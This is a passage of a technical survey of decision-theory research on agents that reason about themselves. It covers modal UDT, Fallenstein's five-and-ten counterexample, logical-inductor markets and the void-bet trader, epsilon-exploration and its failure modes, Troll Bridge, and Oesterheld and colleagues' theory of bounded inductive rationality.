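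One natural repair is "escalating" modal UDT, which moves to a stronger system each time it fails to find a proof, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones failed. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with a still stronger system would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would do well against such predictors. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both halves of the conjecture. In one of its examples, a program that always takes the same action does better than the escalating agent.

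Being good at prediction can also cost the agent money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent is a powerful predictor and will adapt, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Writing 1 is the best reply to 9, but the human wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to reply this way.

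### Fallenstein's counterexample

In 2015 Fallenstein described a failure that involves no rival agent. It is a variant of the five-and-ten problem. Taking the $5 always yields $5. Taking the $10 yields $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, in which case the bill is worthless. Write a1 for "the agent takes the $10" and a2 for "the agent takes the $5". Then

- the agent gets $10 if a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1,
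- the agent gets $5 if a2,
- the agent gets $0 if a1 ∧ □¬a1.

The agent should take the $10. If it does, "the agent does not take the $10" is false, so PA does not prove it and the bill is good. Modal UDT with PA as its proof system takes the $5 anyway.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, then PA proves that it does not", or a1 → □¬a1.

1. Suppose PA proves C. In this universe, taking the $10 while PA proves the opposite means getting $0. So PA also proves "10 leads to 0".
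2. Suppose also that the agent takes the $10. PA proves "5 leads to 5" from the universe's code, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have chosen the $10 only because it found a proof of "10 leads to 10" or "10 leads to 5".
3. Either proof conflicts with "10 leads to 0". PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the $10.
4. Dropping the supposition in step 2: if the agent takes the $10, PA proves that it does not. This is C.
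5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves "10 leads to 0". If the agent took the $10, C would imply that PA had proved a falsehood. So the agent takes the $5.

The argument depends on the agent and the universe using the same system, PA. For an agent with a stronger system, the argument would need a problem written to match. The optimality result does not apply, because PA cannot prove that the problem is fair. Every agent that takes the $10 gets $10, but even for a program that takes it without any reasoning, "it gets $10" amounts to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove.

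Models of PA help explain where the agent's estimate comes from. A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA. Modal UDT can therefore find a proof of "10 leads to 10" exactly when the agent gets $10 in every model where it takes the $10. These models are the agent's hypothetical worlds. In the model consisting of the ordinary natural numbers, □ means real provability and the agent takes the $5. Any model where it takes the $10 must be non-standard, which means it contains extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Some of these can count as codes for proofs that no one could ever write down.

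In such a model, the agent takes the $10 only because there is a "proof" that it does not take it, which triggers the chicken rule built into its search. That same "proof" makes the bill worthless. The agent is right that it gets $0 in every hypothetical world where it takes the $10, but PA has "proved" something false in all of those worlds. The agent needs to know what it would get by taking the bill in a world where proofs can be trusted, and none of its hypothetical worlds meets that condition. Troll Bridge exploits the same weakness in agents with an explicit chicken rule.

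### Whether provable implication is the right "if"

Soares and Fallenstein doubt that "PA proves that a implies o" is the right reading of "if I did a, o would happen". They apply the same search to a program that always returns Low, in a universe where the outcome is worth 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The best option for this program is presumably High. But PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med implies an outcome of 3, and a search that checks Med before High recommends Med. Modal UDT avoids this mistake about itself only through what they call "self-referential trickery".

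Soares explains in *A different angle on UDT* that the trick works because predicting modal UDT requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove it, so a search using ZFC would produce bad recommendations for a modal UDT agent based on PA. The method therefore evaluates an agent's options properly only if the proof system cannot predict the agent. This is a serious defect in a theory of counterfactuals, because a bill's value does not depend on how well someone can predict who takes it.

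A defender can reply that the question about the constant program makes no sense. Soares and Fallenstein themselves ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and Soares is not convinced that any theory could determine what the constant program would have received for choosing High. Fallenstein also proposed a stricter test, under which an action leads to an outcome only if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The stricter test gives no answer about High or Med for the constant program, which seems better than a wrong answer.

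But the stricter test does not catch the mistake about the $10 bill. PA does not prove that the agent avoids the $10, because if it did, it would also prove "10 leads to 10", and the agent would take the bill. So "10 leads to 0" passes, and taking the $5 counts as optimal under the test. In a universe that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it is not, modal UDT proves nothing about either action and falls back on its default. The default may be wrong, but the missing proofs at least show that there is a problem. The $10 case gives no such sign, so it is stronger evidence against reading "if" as provable implication.

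The method also needs a proof of exactly what each action leads to, which is rarely available when the world involves chance. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested looking for proofs of lower bounds on expected utility instead. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that calculates expected utility by conditioning on its own action, but that brings back the undefined 0/0.

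## Exploration and decisions based on a logical inductor's beliefs

An agent that cannot prove the consequences of its actions may still be able to estimate them. To do so, it needs probabilities for logical statements, including statements about its own output, before it has worked out which are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time.

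### A market in logical statements

A logical inductor works like a stock market. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence that day, so 75 cents means 75%. A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market. On day n it might list every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

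The traders are programs that place orders to buy and sell based on the prices so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem prover listed the sentence, each further share would bring a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader's profits would grow without limit although it had risked only a fixed sum. A trader exploits the market, as this one does, if the possible value of its holdings is bounded below but not above, counting every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

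*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that in a simpler market, which paid out only when someone proved a sentence, each price would be the probability that the sentence is provable. If shares are instead valued by consistent truth assignments, a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute can have a sensible probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

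In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. They also reflect patterns, often long before the theorem prover settles the individual cases. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

The market can also handle sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. The definition therefore requires every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

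None of this guarantees good answers about what would follow from a falsehood. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strictly logical answer has been that everything would be true. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs like the 1993 answer while a proof is still far off, but they could not prove that it does. An agent's estimate of what it would get by taking a bill it never takes is also a belief about what would follow from a falsehood.

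### The void bet

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that chooses between the two bills once a day. On day n it chooses A_n, which is 5 or 10, and receives utility U_n = A_n/10. E_n is the expected value according to the inductor's prices on day n. The agent takes the $5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise takes the $10.

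With some logical inductors, the agent ends up always taking the $5 instead of learning to take the $10. Garrabrant's example is a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader spends all of it on conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if a stated condition holds. These bets push the expected utility of taking the $5 to about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 to about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader has therefore lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

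The trader can do this with ordinary shares. Let c be the market's current probability that U_n = 1 given that the agent takes the $10. The trader sells one share of "the agent takes the $10 and U_n = 1" and buys c shares of "the agent takes the $10". The sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent takes the $5, all of these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. The trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10 and U_n = 1.

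Other traders may value the $10 correctly, but they have too little money to move the price. They cannot earn more by betting correctly, because their bets on the $10 are also void. The market therefore meets the definition of a logical inductor even though its estimate for the $10 is wrong. Whether the agent takes the right bill can depend on which trader started out rich.

In the replies to the post, William_S asked whether one could fix the market instead of the agent, by adding rich traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. Sam Eisenstat answered that this would not make the bad trader lose money. Its contracts are void whenever the agent does not take the $10, regardless of the probability the market gave that action, so the trader can lose money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes. He added that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to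 analyse precisely, so researchers often consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, pointed out that modal UDT handles the two bills without a chicken rule, and suggested that the fault lay in approximating proofs by probabilities. Eisenstat agreed that this case can be solved, by making the inductor give probability 1 to everything already proved and respect the rules of propositional logic. The statement "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" follows directly from the definition of U_n. Once it has probability 1, no trader can lower the expected utility of taking the $10, however much money it has, as long as the probability of taking the $10 is above zero. But Eisenstat regarded the two bills as only an illustration. Inductors are meant for problems where the agent cannot prove the consequences of its actions in the time available and must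 generalise from experience, and he thought those would need new ideas.

### Making the agent try both bills

Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take each action with some small probability ε. Garrabrant's exploring agent adds two lines to the original:

```
A_n():
    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε:    return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:    return 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
                             return 5
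    else:                    return 10
```

The agent is deterministic, but it can use its predictions of itself in place of randomness. Suppose it habitually takes the $5. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" drops below ε, the agent takes the $10, and anyone who bought that share cheaply makes a profit. If the price stays above ε and the agent never takes the $10, anyone who sells the share makes a profit. The price therefore settles near ε, just as the price of the self-referential sentence settled near 50 cents. The agent takes the $10 in about a fraction ε of rounds, and no efficient trader can predict which ones.

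The rich trader has to pay on each of those rounds, and its money eventually runs out. The estimate for the $10 then rises to 1, and the agent switches to taking the $10 in all but about an ε share of rounds. Garrabrant states a slightly weaker guarantee, that the lower density of rounds in which the agent takes the $5 is at most ε. This means the running share of $5 choices keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may be higher in between.

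Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict it. If a trader could tell which rounds were exploratory, it would make its false bets about the $10 on the other rounds, where they are void. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same danger in terms of learning. An agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat the current round as a different kind of case, where what it learned from exploring does not apply. They therefore recommend that an agent take a different action when it is too sure which one it will take.

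This rule is closely related to the chicken rule, since replacing 0 with ε in the probabilistic chicken rule gives the first two lines of the exploring agent. The chicken rule only stops the agent from ruling an action out, while exploration also provides a record of each action's outcomes. A higher threshold also improves accuracy. If P(A) is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in P(B & A) becomes an error of 0.1 in P(B | A). However, an exploring agent sometimes takes the worse action, whereas a sound agent never triggers the chicken rule.

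### Actions that cannot be undone

Taking the $5 now and then costs little, but an agent that makes many different decisions will sometimes face an action that is disastrous to try even once. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 forum post, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If such actions exist and the agent never stops exploring, it is certain to take one eventually. The post predicts that an agent able to edit itself would remove its exploration step as it became more capable.

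One reply pointed out that an agent can learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same two bills, and see what happens when the smaller agent takes the $10. It could then make a good choice even in a problem it faces only once, and few agents overall would be harmed. The author answered that the usual form of the agent still explores infinitely often, so being able to learn from others does not make it explore less.

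Another reply expressed doubt that the agent would delete the exploration step, since the agent might recognise that it could no longer evaluate the alternatives without exploring. The same reply reported an observation that Löb's theorem fails if □ means "has probability at least 0.95", so results about agents that trust proofs may be a poor basis for predicting whether exploring agents would keep the step.

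The post itself favours having the agent try an action when it expects to gain more utility from the information than it loses by exploring, and does not expect a trap. This seems closer to how a sensible person experiments. But it requires an agent that adds up utility over many rounds, whereas the agent in Garrabrant's setting tries to maximise each round's utility separately. The agent can also get stuck, because if it starts out convinced that an action is a trap, it will never test that belief.

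### Learning the wrong lesson from a random action

Exploration can mislead an agent even when every action is safe, because it shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, and taking the same action habitually may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the applicant steals at random to explore, the interviewer may not predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. An applicant who learns from such thefts concludes that stealing is a good strategy. If they then steal habitually, the interviewer can see this and will not hire them.

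Garrabrant makes the point precisely with a version of Newcomb's problem. The exploring agent stays the same, but its utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a small payoff for the bill it takes and a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor is the agent's own logical inductor, so it has no information that the agent lacks. An agent that almost always takes the $5 gets about 0.105 per round, while one that almost always takes the $10 gets about 0.01.

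The agent learns to take the $10. When it decides, it can look up P_n(A_n = 5), which is the same whichever bill it then takes, because the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore. So whichever bill the agent usually takes, its data show that taking the $10 brings 5 thousandths more than taking the $5. It never learns that a habit of taking the $5 would bring about 95 thousandths more per round than a habit of taking the $10.

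The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy its move, and both begin by cooperating. The opponent cannot predict the agent's random defections, so it still cooperates in those rounds. The agent does better in them and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, while the agent continues to treat the opponent's move as independent of its own.

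A stronger predictor would remove this difficulty, since it could foresee the exploratory choices and reward or punish them like any others. Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain. Each day the agent learns a random bit that the predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets the large reward to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1. Once it sees a 0, it can no longer get the large reward and takes the $10, so the predictor never expects it to take the $5. Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing a policy using the agent's original beliefs, from before any observation. A logical inductor has no suitable original beliefs, because it sets its early prices before doing most of its reasoning.

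*Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post, proposes making decisions with an earlier stage of the inductor. Other agents that have run for longer can then predict the exploration, so an action has more similar results whether it is taken at random or habitually. But the earlier stage also has worse beliefs, so the post suggests using it only to choose a policy.

### Exploring less and less often

An agent that explores with a fixed probability ε never gets closer to perfect play. It would be better to explore less over time, but the exploration probabilities must still sum to infinity, or a rich trader could outlast the exploration. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on round n, the probabilities sum to 1, so the trader loses its bet about once on average. If the agent explores with probability 1/n, the rate still falls to zero but the sum grows without limit, and a trader that bets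 against the $10 on every round goes broke.

A trader can survive by making its false bets only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration probabilities on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the trader loses only a limited amount. It can therefore keep the agent away from the $10 on infinitely many rounds, which could be the ones that matter most. The same strategy works against any exploration rate that falls to zero and is easy to compute, if the trader bets on a sparse enough set of rounds.

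When the agent explores by predicting itself, traders can stop the exploration on the sparse rounds. One trader keeps the estimate for the $10 low. Another keeps the price of "the agent takes the $10" just above that round's threshold, so the agent never explores. The second trader's shares turn out worthless, but they are so cheap that its total loss stays limited.

The remedy is to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of rounds that a trader could pick out. Each infinite set X that an efficient program can recognise gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. If round n is the kth member of X, then X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring on round n. The total over all sets still falls to zero as n grows, but the agent explores on the kth member of X with probability at least p(X)/k, and the sum of these probabilities over k is infinite. Traders must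 be efficient programs, so none of them can pick out an infinite set of rounds on which the agent explores only finitely often.

When each action affects only its own round, this removes the long-run loss from exploring. It does not help with traps, because the agent still tries every action infinitely often. It also does not help with Newcomb's problem, where even rare exploration causes trouble because it is unpredictable.

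### Troll Bridge for an agent that learns

In the natural version of Troll Bridge for an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of its exploration step. Demski considered an exploring logical-inductor agent that meets this troll repeatedly. The agent may cross for a long time and collect the 10 each time, apparently having learned that crossing is safe. Eventually it finds the Löbian proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and stops. Demski stated this result without publishing the full proof.

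*Musings on Exploration* objects that the test is unfair. An agent learns about causes largely by trying things at random, and this troll punishes it for doing so. A similar troll could defeat almost any learning algorithm that explores. But an ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, crosses and keeps crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. It is harder to blame the troll for the logical-inductor agent's failure, because that agent stops crossing after a long record of success, on the basis of a proof that its own experience contradicts.

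### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimating the value of actions the agent does not take. In each round, every hypothesis on a list recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent estimates the reward it will get. The theory requires that, in the long run, these estimates not exceed the actual rewards on average. It also requires that if the agent rejects a hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have followed that hypothesis's advice in enough rounds for the total shortfall between promises and rewards to grow without limit.

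An agent can meet these demands by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so one that has run out of money can eventually bid again. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero on average, which keeps the agent's estimates from being too high in the long run.

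In the choice between the two bills, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some point on the agent's estimate must be 1, and since its estimates may not be too high on average, it must take the $10 in nearly every round. The rich trader's trick isn't available to a hypothesis, which can win only by predicting a high reward for the action it recommends and has no way to bet that some other action would turn out badly.

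The general theorem is that if one action reliably yields at least some minimum reward whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the action and the minimum, then the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least that minimum. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore learns to take one box. The theorem guarantees little in Garrabrant's variant, where an unexpected $5 gives a reward of only 5 thousandths. Two such agents playing a prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, but under the theory they can also end up defecting.

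Oesterheld and colleagues considered using a logical inductor with random exploration instead, but they object to a theory of rationality that requires an agent to randomise. They also reject minimising regret, the usual standard for learning algorithms. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward of the best available action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second box would have added 0.25. An agent that always takes both boxes has no regret but gets 0.25. Minimising regret would therefore lead the agent to choose the policy with the lower reward.

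Oesterheld and colleagues' agent still has to experiment, because testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends. The agent judges each round only by that round's reward, so it has no protection against actions with lasting bad effects. All its guarantees concern the long run. It also lacks a logical inductor's coherent beliefs about logic. The researchers ask whether a stronger version of their requirements for the agent could provide such beliefs, and they conjecture that one could build an agent of their kind from a logical inductor that explores.
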